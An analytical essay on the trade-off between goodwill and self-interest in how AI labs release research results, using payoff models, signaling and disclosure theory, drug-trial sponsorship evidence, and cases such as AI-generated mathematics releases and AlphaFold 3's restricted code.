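# Goodwill and self-interest in how AI labs release research results

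## What labs gain from releasing results and what researchers need

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published results that change what specialists work on, including predictions of protein shapes, proofs in pure mathematics and attacks on cryptographic systems. The company gets press coverage and evidence of what its model can do. The specialists have to check the work, find out who deserves credit for its ideas and decide what to do next. Often the same way of releasing a result suits both, but sometimes the company has to choose between helping the specialists and helping itself.

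A *research output* is any result a lab could publish, such as a proof, prediction, dataset, test score or paper. The lab's *disclosure choice* is its decision about whether, when, where and in what form to publish that output, and what to leave out. For example, a lab can post a proof with the prompts that produced it, the proof alone, or only a statement that a proof exists.

*Publicity value* is what the lab gains from attention, such as customers, investors, recruits and standing relative to rivals. *Evaluation value* is what it learns about its model by trying it on hard problems and having someone check the answers. *Goodwill* is a wish to benefit researchers or the public, as distinct from a wish to be known for it. An *externality* is a harm or benefit of a release to people who had no part in the decision, such as a doctoral student whose thesis problem the release solves, or a colleague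 who can use one of its lemmas.

### The lab's side

Labs gain commercially from releasing results. Solving a famous problem shows customers and investors that a lab's model can do difficult work. Many scientists like to publish, so letting them do so makes hiring easier. The first lab to reach a result also gets most of the attention. In September 2026, Howlett's article on a protest declaration by Fields Medal winners, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, described AI companies as racing to solve the best-known open problems to demonstrate their models. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, complained that announcing results by press release "seeks publicity for new results on market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate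 them.

Releasing results also brings a lab help from outside experts. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof and posted all ten attempts. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct. The company had first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis persuaded it otherwise. Outsiders had found a mistake that the company had missed, which is valuable information for a team training its next model.

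The episode also shows a risk, since OpenAI's mistake was now public. But admitting it may have helped the company. In the post, OpenAI described its own process as "not as clean as we would like", and researchers have more reason to trust a lab that admits such flaws.

The other risk is that methods leak. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, pointed out that knowing something can be done is a large step towards finding out how, so even announcing a result without the method helps rivals a little. But if a lab keeps the method secret, scientists find the result less dependable, as David also observed.

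### Testing a model and publishing its results

Arguments about releases often confuse a lab's decision to try its model on open problems with its later decision to publish the results. Trying the problems helps the lab evaluate its model even if it never publishes, provided that it can check the answers. Sometimes it can do so without help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, for example, has a set of unsolved problems that includes only those whose solutions a computer program can verify. Publishing brings publicity, and it also brings outside readers who can check the many proofs that no simple program can verify, without the lab having to pay them.

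People can object separately to how a lab tests its models and to how it releases the results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that the wider scientific community cannot use. Since labs were already doing this, the group also asked them to release any significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. A lab could follow the second request without following the first.

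In October 2026, OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice for the form of its release. It also defended further testing of internal models, arguing that such tests speed up the development of tools for scientists. That argument supports testing but not any particular way of publishing, since a lab that wanted only better tools could run the same tests without releasing the results. But mathematicians would then keep working on problems that the lab had already solved.

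### Why labs use mathematics

Mathematics serves both purposes unusually well. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI argued that a proof requires consistent reasoning over hours or even years, and that a single mistake destroys the whole argument. A model that can produce one must be able to find and repair its own errors. The problems are also clearly stated, and the answers can be checked. Bubeck hopes the ability will carry over to biology and materials science, much as students learn mathematics to think logically, though not all of them will write proofs.

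OpenAI has held some version of this view since at least December 2024. At an event that month, recorded in *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025), its research head Mark Chen said the company was doing less work on formal, computer-checked mathematics than at some earlier times because it wanted to explore reasoning in full generality. He hoped that reasoning in computer science and mathematics would be fairly similar.

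Mathematical results are often laborious to check, even if checking is easy in principle. Problem 2 of First Proof showed this, and OpenAI conceded in its own post that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Bubeck's colleague Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor, used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimization theory in about twelve hours, but he spent those hours catching the model's errors and steering it. Alper and colleagues treat the carry-over from mathematics to other fields as an assumption, and they object to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure a commercial product's general reasoning. They also give a more practical reason for the industry's interest: a computer can check formal proofs without human help, so labs can generate and grade problems in vast numbers and train models on the results.

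Solving an open problem is attractive as publicity because even people who can't follow a proof about fluid equations can understand that the problem had been open for decades.

### What researchers need

Researchers need a result to be correct, and they can check it in several ways. Authors usually start by posting a *preprint*, a paper that anyone can read before a journal has accepted it. In *peer review*, a journal editor then sends the paper to other specialists, who look for errors and judge whether it deserves publication. This can take years for a hard proof. In *formalization*, a person or a model rewrites the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer verifies every step.

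A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians were asking about. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's October release four days after it appeared. They reported that 42 percent of the results had complete Lean certificates, but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal at the frontier of mathematics.

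A correct proof can still leave a lot of work to do. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, AGMAI asks labs to search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever had them first, even if the model found them independently. Researchers' careers depend on these citations. AGMAI also asks for papers in the ordinary style of the field, with friendly introductions and precise theorem statements, and this matters because most mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, which they can't learn from a file that only a computer can follow.

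Researchers need time to absorb results and access to the tools. Alper and colleagues include among their field's values that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument, and they worry about researchers who cannot get the systems that others use. Students also need problems at their own level to remain unsolved. Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at Korea's Institute for Basic Science, fears that running a model on masses of problems and solving a few of them will cut down the field's seedlings, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*.

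In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that it may take a community of mathematicians to understand what an AI system produces, and that this is "not necessarily a bug". He compared it with the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that runs to thousands of pages and that no one person can fully understand. The comparison is a good answer to the view that understanding must arrive with the proof, but a weaker answer to the complaint about the labour of interpreting proofs, because readers of an AI lab's proofs, unlike the group theorists, did not choose the project.

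### Credit and secrecy

Economists have asked why scientists publish ideas that others can easily copy. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, traced the difference between science and commercial technology to their systems of reward. In science, credit goes to whoever publishes first, so scientists have to publish a finding to get credit for it. A firm earns money from knowledge that others cannot use, so it keeps the knowledge secret or patents it. David illustrated the reward for being first in science by comparing research with coal mining, where a second miner earns about as much for a ton as the first did, while a second paper with the same finding earns its author very little.

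An AI lab sells access to its models, not theorems, so it can publish a theorem, get credit for being first, and still keep the system that found it secret. One would therefore expect labs to release proofs freely but share little about prompts or failed attempts and give little access. OpenAI's October release fits this only partly. Leech and colleagues found prompts for just ten of the proofs, but OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000, which readers need to interpret the count of successes.

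Scientists who publish first get more credit than those who publish second, but far from all of it. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races in structural biology in which separate teams had solved the structure of the same molecule without knowing of each other. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning papers, or 44 percent of the two papers' combined total. Structural biologists expected a penalty of 59 percent. Press coverage of AI labs may well be split more unevenly than citations, because a newspaper has little reason to report the same breakthrough twice.

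Fear of losing the race to publish can lower the quality of research. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who weighs the quality gained from another month's work against the risk that someone else publishes in that month. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work. In records of protein structures, Hill and Stein found that structures with more potential drew more competition, and that teams finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

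### A payoff model

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) provides a framework for separating scientists' incentives from society's outcomes, and a small model can do the same for a lab and a research field:

Lab's payoff = E + P + C − X − M − K

Field's payoff = B − H − S

For the lab, E is the release's value for evaluation, P is its value for publicity, and C is the value of outside checking and researchers' trust. X is the expected loss from exposed errors, M is the loss from leaked methods, and K is the resources spent preparing the release. For the field, B is the usefulness of the result, H is the hours researchers spend checking, tracing sources and rewriting, and S is what students and others lose when the problem is no longer open.

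Once the lab has run the test and checked what it can, it has E whether or not it releases the results, so E doesn't affect the decision to release. H and S are the externality, and they don't appear in the lab's line. Some of the hours in H also count in C, as free checking for the lab.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has a proof and can post it today, or spend a month and $200,000 adding citations, a readable text and a Lean version. The publicity is worth $5 million if the lab is first and $1 million if it is second, and there is a 20 percent chance that a rival posts its own raw proof during the month. An exposed error would cost the lab $2 million, and the chance of one is 25 percent if the lab posts today and 5 percent after the month's work. The field would spend 4,000 hours on a raw proof and 1,000 on a prepared one. If the lab waits, other people waste 500 hours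 on a problem it has already solved. C, M and S are the same in both cases.

| | Release today | Release in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected publicity value | $5.0m | $4.2m |
| Expected cost of an exposed error | $0.5m | $0.1m |
| Preparation | none | $0.2m |
| **Lab's payoff** | **$4.5m** | **$3.9m** |
| Expected hours of checking and rewriting | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Hours wasted on the solved problem | none | 500 |
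| **Field's cost in hours** | **4,000** | **2,100** |

The 1,600 hours account for the one-in-five chance that the rival's raw proof comes out first and the field has to do all the work anyway. Releasing today is worth $600,000 more to the lab, but waiting would save the field 1,900 hours.

The rival causes nearly all of this conflict. Waiting saves the lab $400,000 in expected embarrassment and costs $200,000 in preparation, so with no competitor in sight the lab would take the month out of self-interest alone. With these numbers, the lab and the field both prefer waiting as long as the chance of a rival publishing first is below 5 percent. Even at 20 percent, both would prefer it if an exposed error cost the lab more than $5 million or if second place were worth more than $4 million. Some journals have taken steps to make second place worth more. Hill and Stein mention grace periods during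 which editors will still consider a scooped paper. If the delay wasted more than 2,400 hours of other people's work, the field would agree with the lab that the raw proof should come out today.

Mathematicians may sometimes want a result sooner than a lab does, for example if the lab is holding back a finished proof for a product launch. They would also nearly always like to see more prompts and failed attempts than a lab worried about M would choose to publish.

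The rival gains most of what the lab loses by waiting. In this example, if all labs took the month and trusted each other to do so, none would lose its place and each would be $200,000 better off. A lab acting alone can't get that result, even with good intentions. To make up for the $600,000, it would have to value each hour it saved the mathematicians at about $316. So a lab with goodwill might still publish today and release a worse paper than an indifferent lab with no close rival, which would take the month.

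## How to test a claim about a company's motives

To say that a lab published a proof "for the publicity" is to claim that the prospect of attention caused the decision, and that the lab would have chosen differently without it. A claim of goodwill has the same form. If a lab spent a month adding citations to a proof because it wanted to help mathematicians, then it would have skipped that work without that wish. Nobody can observe what a company would have done with other aims, so the evidence for either claim is always indirect.

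Three other questions often get mixed up with the question of motive. The first is whether the release did good, which depends on what happened to researchers afterwards. A company that cares only about attention can still save a field years of work. The second is whether the result is true, which depends on the proof. The third is whether the company's staff knew how the release would harm other people. The answer limits what anyone can say about motive, because a lab can't have weighed the harm to a doctoral student if nobody there had thought of the student. Once someone has told the lab about such students, its next release is better evidence of how much it cares.

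Companies usually have several aims at once, and more than one may be enough to produce the same choice. Suppose a lab would have posted a proof for the press coverage alone, and would also have posted it for the mathematicians' sake alone. The posting then doesn't help us decide which aim mattered. Smaller choices within the release, such as the date or what the lab left out, are more useful when the aims would lead to different decisions. In the previous section's example, the aims led to different decisions about waiting a month only when a rival was close.

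A company is made up of people who want different things. The researcher who found a proof may want colleagues to read it, the communications staff may want coverage, and an executive may be thinking about the next funding round. All of them can be sincere. So a claim about "the company's motive" should specify which decision it explains and, if possible, who made it. A researcher's account of why she worked on a problem is good evidence of her own motives, but poor evidence of why the company announced the result the day before a competitor's announcement.

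### Six tests

The table lists six things to look for, with what would count for and against the claim that goodwill shaped a release.

| Test | For goodwill | Against goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| What would the lab have done under each motive? | It made choices that helped researchers and that a lab seeking only attention would have made differently | Its choices make sense only as a way to get attention |
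| What costs did it accept? | It gave up something that an indifferent lab would have kept | It gave up nothing, or expected to get more back in reputation than it spent |
| How did it treat failures? | It published failed attempts and unflattering results that outsiders could not have found | It reported its successes and left out failures that it had on record |
| How did it respond to requests from affected researchers? | It changed something it would have preferred to keep, or gave reasons for refusing that researchers could assess | It adopted only the requests that cost it nothing, or did not answer |
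| Did it keep its promises? | It did what it had promised after public attention had moved on | It let dated promises lapse without explanation |
| What do internal documents, filings or testimony show? | Staff discussed researchers' interests before the decision, and the discussion changed it | Staff chose the date and form to suit press coverage or to beat a rival |

The first test works best if people write down what each motive predicts before they look at what the lab did, because it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards. For example, a lab that wanted attention might hold a finished proof until a product launch, while a lab that wanted to help mathematicians would send it straight away to the people working on the problem. Holding the proof for six weeks would be some evidence against goodwill, but the lab might have spent those weeks checking it. Outsiders often don't know what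 other options the lab had.

A lab's response to a request is hard to interpret when the affected researchers disagree. Some mathematicians want a proof immediately and others want time to finish their own, so a lab that refuses one group may be listening to the other. The best evidence comes from requests that nearly everyone in the field supports and that the lab would rather not grant. It takes months or years to find out whether a company has kept a promise. A company can also break a promise because it has run out of money or lost the staff who made it.

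Internal records come closest to showing why people made a decision, but somebody has usually selected or edited them. Lawyers help write the documents a company files before selling shares, and those documents are for investors, so they would emphasize commercial reasons even if most of the company's staff were idealists. Former employees and litigants may have grievances. An email written before a dispute began is stronger evidence than a statement made afterwards, because the writer had less reason to prepare a defence.

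### Which costs count

It seems natural to trust a company more when its conduct costs it something. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this is justified. In his model, employers can't tell how productive applicants will be before hiring them. In his example, some applicants will produce 1 unit of value and the others 2, and education doesn't change their productivity. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, including time and effort as well as money.

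Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the 1 they would get without it if *y*\* is more than 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is less than 2. So if *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, and employers turn out to be right that educated applicants are more productive. But if education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

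A costly signal is therefore evidence of goodwill only if it costs more for a lab without goodwill than for a lab with it. The cost can differ because a lab that cares about researchers values what they gain, which offsets part of the expense. In the previous section's example, waiting a month cost the lab $600,000 and saved mathematicians 1,900 hours. A lab that valued each of those hours at $200 would value the saving at $380,000, so its net cost would be $220,000.

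That example left out any reputation the lab might gain by waiting. If the reputation is worth $400,000, the lab with goodwill waits and the indifferent lab doesn't, so observers can tell them apart. If it is worth $1 million, both labs wait and observers learn nothing. If it is worth $100,000, neither lab waits. So good conduct is weaker evidence of goodwill when a good reputation is worth a lot of money, as it may be when a company is about to sell shares to the public.

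Spence restricted his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. AI labs publish often enough to build one, and even an indifferent lab might behave well for years to protect it. Acts that few people will notice are therefore better evidence of goodwill than acts a lab announces. Observers can also mistake wealth for goodwill, since a rich lab can more easily give up $600,000 than a poor one.

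### What readers can infer from silence

If a lab says nothing about its failures, readers must decide what to infer from its silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied the same problem with a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of information he has about his product. He can't lie, because the buyer can check what he reports. The buyer knows the salesman wants a sale, and so assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable. The salesman's best strategy is therefore to disclose everything.

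In an invented example, three labs have tried the same 200 problems and solved 10, 40 and 100 of them. Readers know the three scores but not which lab got which. If a lab doesn't report its score, they estimate it as the average of the scores the lab might have.

1. If no lab publishes its score, readers credit each with 50. The lab that solved 100 does better by publishing.
2. Readers now know that the two silent labs solved 10 and 40, so they credit each with 25. The lab that solved 40 does better by publishing.
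3. The only silent lab left must have solved 10, and readers know this as surely as if it had published.

The argument assumes that disclosure doesn't harm the lab. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies may withhold weaker results when disclosure is harmful. Suppose that publishing a score hurts a lab by as much as 40 solved problems are worth to its standing, perhaps because rivals could learn about its methods from the details. The lab that solved 100 still publishes, since it is left with the equivalent of 60, more than the 50 it would get if every lab stayed silent. The lab that solved 40 would be left with nothing, so it stays silent. Readers credit both silent labs with 25, which underrates the lab that solved 40 and overrates the other.

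Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarises Verrecchia's result that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news has to be before a manager will release it. Silence can then mean that the news is bad, or that it is good but not good enough to justify the cost. The cost may also fall with time. Zhu's slides on Verrecchia's paper, titled *Verrecchia (1983)*, use this to connect the model with delays in company reports, because firms release news they had held back when the cost drops. An AI lab might likewise publish its methods a year late because its rivals have better ones by then.

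Milgrom's argument also holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Outsiders often can't tell this about an AI lab, because they may not know whether it tried a problem, and a lab that never counted its failures has no count to publish. So silence is a bad sign mainly when the lab almost certainly has the information and could release it with little effort or risk. The number of problems it attempted usually meets both conditions, which is a good reason to take AGMAI's request for counts of failed attempts seriously. The full transcripts of those attempts could reveal much more about the model, so a lab that withholds them may only be protecting its methods.

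In another version of the model, the buyer has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he has heard. It is sensible to read a lab's announcement of its five best proofs the same way, since its other proofs are probably no more impressive than the weakest of the five.

Real people are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about information that was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. A lab may therefore gain by hiding failures, even though perfectly rational readers would infer them.

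### Weighing the evidence

Some tests produce much stronger evidence than others. Milgrom defined neutral news as an observation that is equally likely whatever the truth is. Such news should not change anyone's beliefs. For other evidence, Bayes' theorem says that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two explanations.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that goodwill affected how a lab released a proof. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

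| What the lab did | Probability if goodwill mattered | Probability if it did not | Ratio | Chance that goodwill mattered, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted a correct proof of a famous problem | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Published a full list of its failures | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Did not publish such a list | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

Posting the proof barely changes the odds that goodwill mattered, because almost any lab would do it. Few indifferent labs would publish the list, so publishing it multiplies those odds by six. A more cynical observer, who started with a 10 percent chance that goodwill mattered, would move to 40 percent. The cynic and the neutral observer would still disagree about how likely goodwill is, but they can agree on how much the list changes the odds.

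You can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent under each explanation. Suppose the lab publishes a list of its failures, writes a blog post about the list, and has an executive praise the lab's openness in an interview. Someone who counted each at a ratio of 6 would multiply the odds by 216 and be more than 99 percent sure of goodwill. But any lab that published the list would probably also advertise it, so the blog post and the interview add almost no evidence. Likewise, several newspapers carrying the same wire story count as one piece of evidence.

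Two pieces of evidence can also overlap partly. For example, thorough citations might have a probability of 50 percent with goodwill and 20 percent without it, which would multiply the odds of goodwill by 2.5. If the citations were independent of the list of failures, the two together would raise the chance of goodwill to 94 percent. But the same careful editor may have prepared both. If a lab that has published its failures would include thorough citations 80 percent of the time with goodwill and 70 percent of the time without it, the citations multiply the odds by only 1.14, and the chance is 87 percent.

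Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities for AI labs, and people will disagree about them. The arithmetic is still useful because observers have to estimate how likely the act would be under the explanation they don't favour. People who are sure of a company's motives tend to leave out this estimate.

A release that helps researchers is weak evidence of goodwill. Useful results also bring good publicity, so a lab without goodwill would have had reason to release the same thing. Harm is equally weak evidence of indifference if nobody at the lab could have foreseen it.

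Another mistake is to treat everything a company does as proof of self-interest. A critic might say a lab is protecting its image when it hides its failures and trying to improve that image when it publishes them. Either explanation might be right in a particular case, but publishing and not publishing can't both be evidence of self-interest. In the table, publishing the list raises the chance of goodwill from 50 to 86 percent, so not publishing it has to lower the chance, here to 31 percent. A critic who would draw the same conclusion either way has learned nothing about the lab's motives from what it did. Admirers make the same mistake if they take publication as generosity and secrecy as responsible caution.

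### What research on drug companies adds

It is a mistake to dismiss a true result because its publisher profits from it, but there are good reasons to be wary of company-funded research. The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would.

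Poor methods don't seem to explain why sponsored drug studies favor sponsors' products. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. However, sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their results. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality, and the evidence on harmful effects was too thin to show a difference either way. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions, and a check of the trial's methods would miss much of this.

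More recent work shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

Comparisons like these have a weakness, because companies may choose to fund trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

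Oostrom found that publication bias could explain most of the gap, because trials with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when she included unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length or choice of patients did not explain it. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other practices changed in the same period.

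This evidence shows effects but doesn't establish what anyone intended. A drug company could produce the whole gap through fraud, or through staff deciding, one trial at a time, that a disappointing result wasn't worth writing up. The remedy in both cases is to make visible which results were selected for publication.

An AI lab that hides its failed attempts at proofs can mislead readers about its model, but not about whether the published proofs are correct, since mathematicians can check those without trusting the company. If the lab reports ten solved problems and leaves out the number it attempted, all ten theorems can be true while readers get a badly inflated idea of what the model can do. Similarly, publishing only the favourable trials of a drug makes it look better than it is, because each trial gives an estimate that can be wrong by chance. Test scores are even more like drug trials,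 especially if the lab chooses the test and decides afterwards which scores to report.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI labs. The 49 percent figure comes from research on antidepressants and antipsychotics, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that much less is known about industry funding even in basic medical science. It would be reasonable to discount a lab's claims about its own model, but nobody knows by how much. There is no similar reason to discount a proof that independent mathematicians have checked.

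### Safety warnings in September 2026

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, asked what the companies stood to gain from saying so. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the US midterm elections were near. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators in the story thought the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

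The critics had different theories of how the warnings would benefit the companies. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of threats to humanity distracts from existing problems such as the use of AI in war. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes argued that the companies were courting investors. He said they could block the growth of smaller competitors and build "a wall or a moat" around the industry by presenting themselves as the safest bet.

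The companies say they believe the danger is real. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

The warnings alone are weak evidence of motive, because a company might issue them whether it feared its own technology or expected to profit from looking responsible. Anthropic's reply is stronger, if its record is as it says, because a share sale in 2026 can't explain a position it took years earlier. The sale might still explain why it spoke so forcefully that month. Both sides may also be right, since an executive can believe a warning and time it with investors in mind.

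OpenAI's pause would be stronger evidence of goodwill if rivals could use the time to catch up. OpenAI would give up less if rivals paused too, and its representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing. Outsiders would also need to know how long the pause lasted and whether OpenAI had other reasons for it, such as a shortage of computing power.

The same episode shows that employees and management can want different things. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned that month and called for a pause in development. Giving up a job is expensive, and it seems unlikely that he resigned to help Anthropic sell shares. But according to ABC News, the companies saw his post as a chance to advertise their own safety work. His resignation is evidence that he was sincere, and perhaps that colleagues who share his fears are too, but it is not evidence about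 the motives of the executives who decided how to respond.

One could test Rolfes's theory by looking at which rules the companies go on to support. If the companies mainly want to keep out competitors, they should favour requirements that a small firm can't afford and resist any that apply only to the largest models. If they mainly fear the technology, they should accept strict rules for the largest models even where small firms are exempt.

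## AlphaFold: open protein predictions, then a restricted successor

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can cheaply read the amino acid sequence from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. They have long wanted a program that predicts the shape from the sequence, because the shape can suggest how a mutation causes disease or where a drug might attach. When experimenters find a shape, they deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Developers use these shapes to build and check prediction methods, as *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* explains.

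A program may do well on structures in the archive only because it has learned from them, so the field runs a test every two years called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, teams submit predictions from the sequences alone, and independent assessors compare the two. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, though by a small margin, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won by a large margin. DeepMind learned from CASP how good its model was, and biologists could trust the result because the company had neither chosen the problems nor seen the answers.

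### AlphaFold 2 and the free database

In 2021 DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* and let anyone download the code and the trained model. With the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public research body, it also opened a free database of predicted protein structures. The database grew to more than 200 million structures in 2022, so biologists could usually look up the likely shape of a known protein.

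*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, by Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), reports that by November 2025 the website had had about 4.5 million users, who had downloaded more than 18,000 archives, each covering the proteins of a whole organism. The team includes staff of EMBL-EBI and Google DeepMind. Specific uses of the predictions are better evidence than website visits of how much research they made possible. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes biologists using predictions to find mistakes in structures that others had built from experimental data, where the amino acids were in the right order but shifted along the chain. Crystallographers also used predictions to supply information that their X-ray measurements don't record. Another group divided more than 165 million of the predicted proteins into their component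 parts, and the database now includes the results.

The database needs upkeep because biologists keep correcting the protein sequences. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, compared its 20,504 full-length human entries with the June 2025 release of UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences, and found conflicts in 631, about 3 percent. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledged that the database had fallen several years behind UniProt, and their update synchronized the two again.

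### AlphaFold 3 and the open letter

AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of single proteins. Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, so a drug designer also needs to know how the two fit together. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The new model could predict this fit, as well as the shapes of complexes containing DNA and RNA.

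This time the companies released no code. The paper, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run. Researchers could use the model for free through a website, but only for non-commercial work and up to ten times a day. They could include only small molecules from a short list.

Ten structural and computational biologists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, objected in a letter to *Nature* titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argued that nobody could test one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims, about drug-like molecules, because the server would not accept new ones. The daily limit also ruled out large checks. The paper's main test set had 8,856 complexes, so one person running each once would have needed almost two and a half years. Turning the pseudocode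 into a working program would take other groups months. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions but objected to a company gaining the prestige of a scientific paper without letting readers reproduce the results. They wrote that this amount of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". Much of their complaint was about *Nature*, which they said had unequally applied its written policies on sharing code with reviewers and readers. The letter eventually gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

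*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish without open code. She appeared to cite biosecurity and ethical concerns, according to an opinion piece in Undark, which noted that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. DeepMind had said that the server struck the right balance between access for researchers and protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

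DeepMind changed course within days. After more than 500 people signed the letter, members of the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, just inside the deadline. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but it doesn't work without the *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. Only academics could get those, and they had to fill in a form. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues to expect approval in two or three days.

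### Isomorphic Labs and its private successor

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is also chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, which he founded in 2021 within Alphabet, Google's parent company, to design drugs with AI. Isomorphic has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and it is developing drugs of its own. A competitor with AlphaFold 3's weights could have used them to look for the same drugs.

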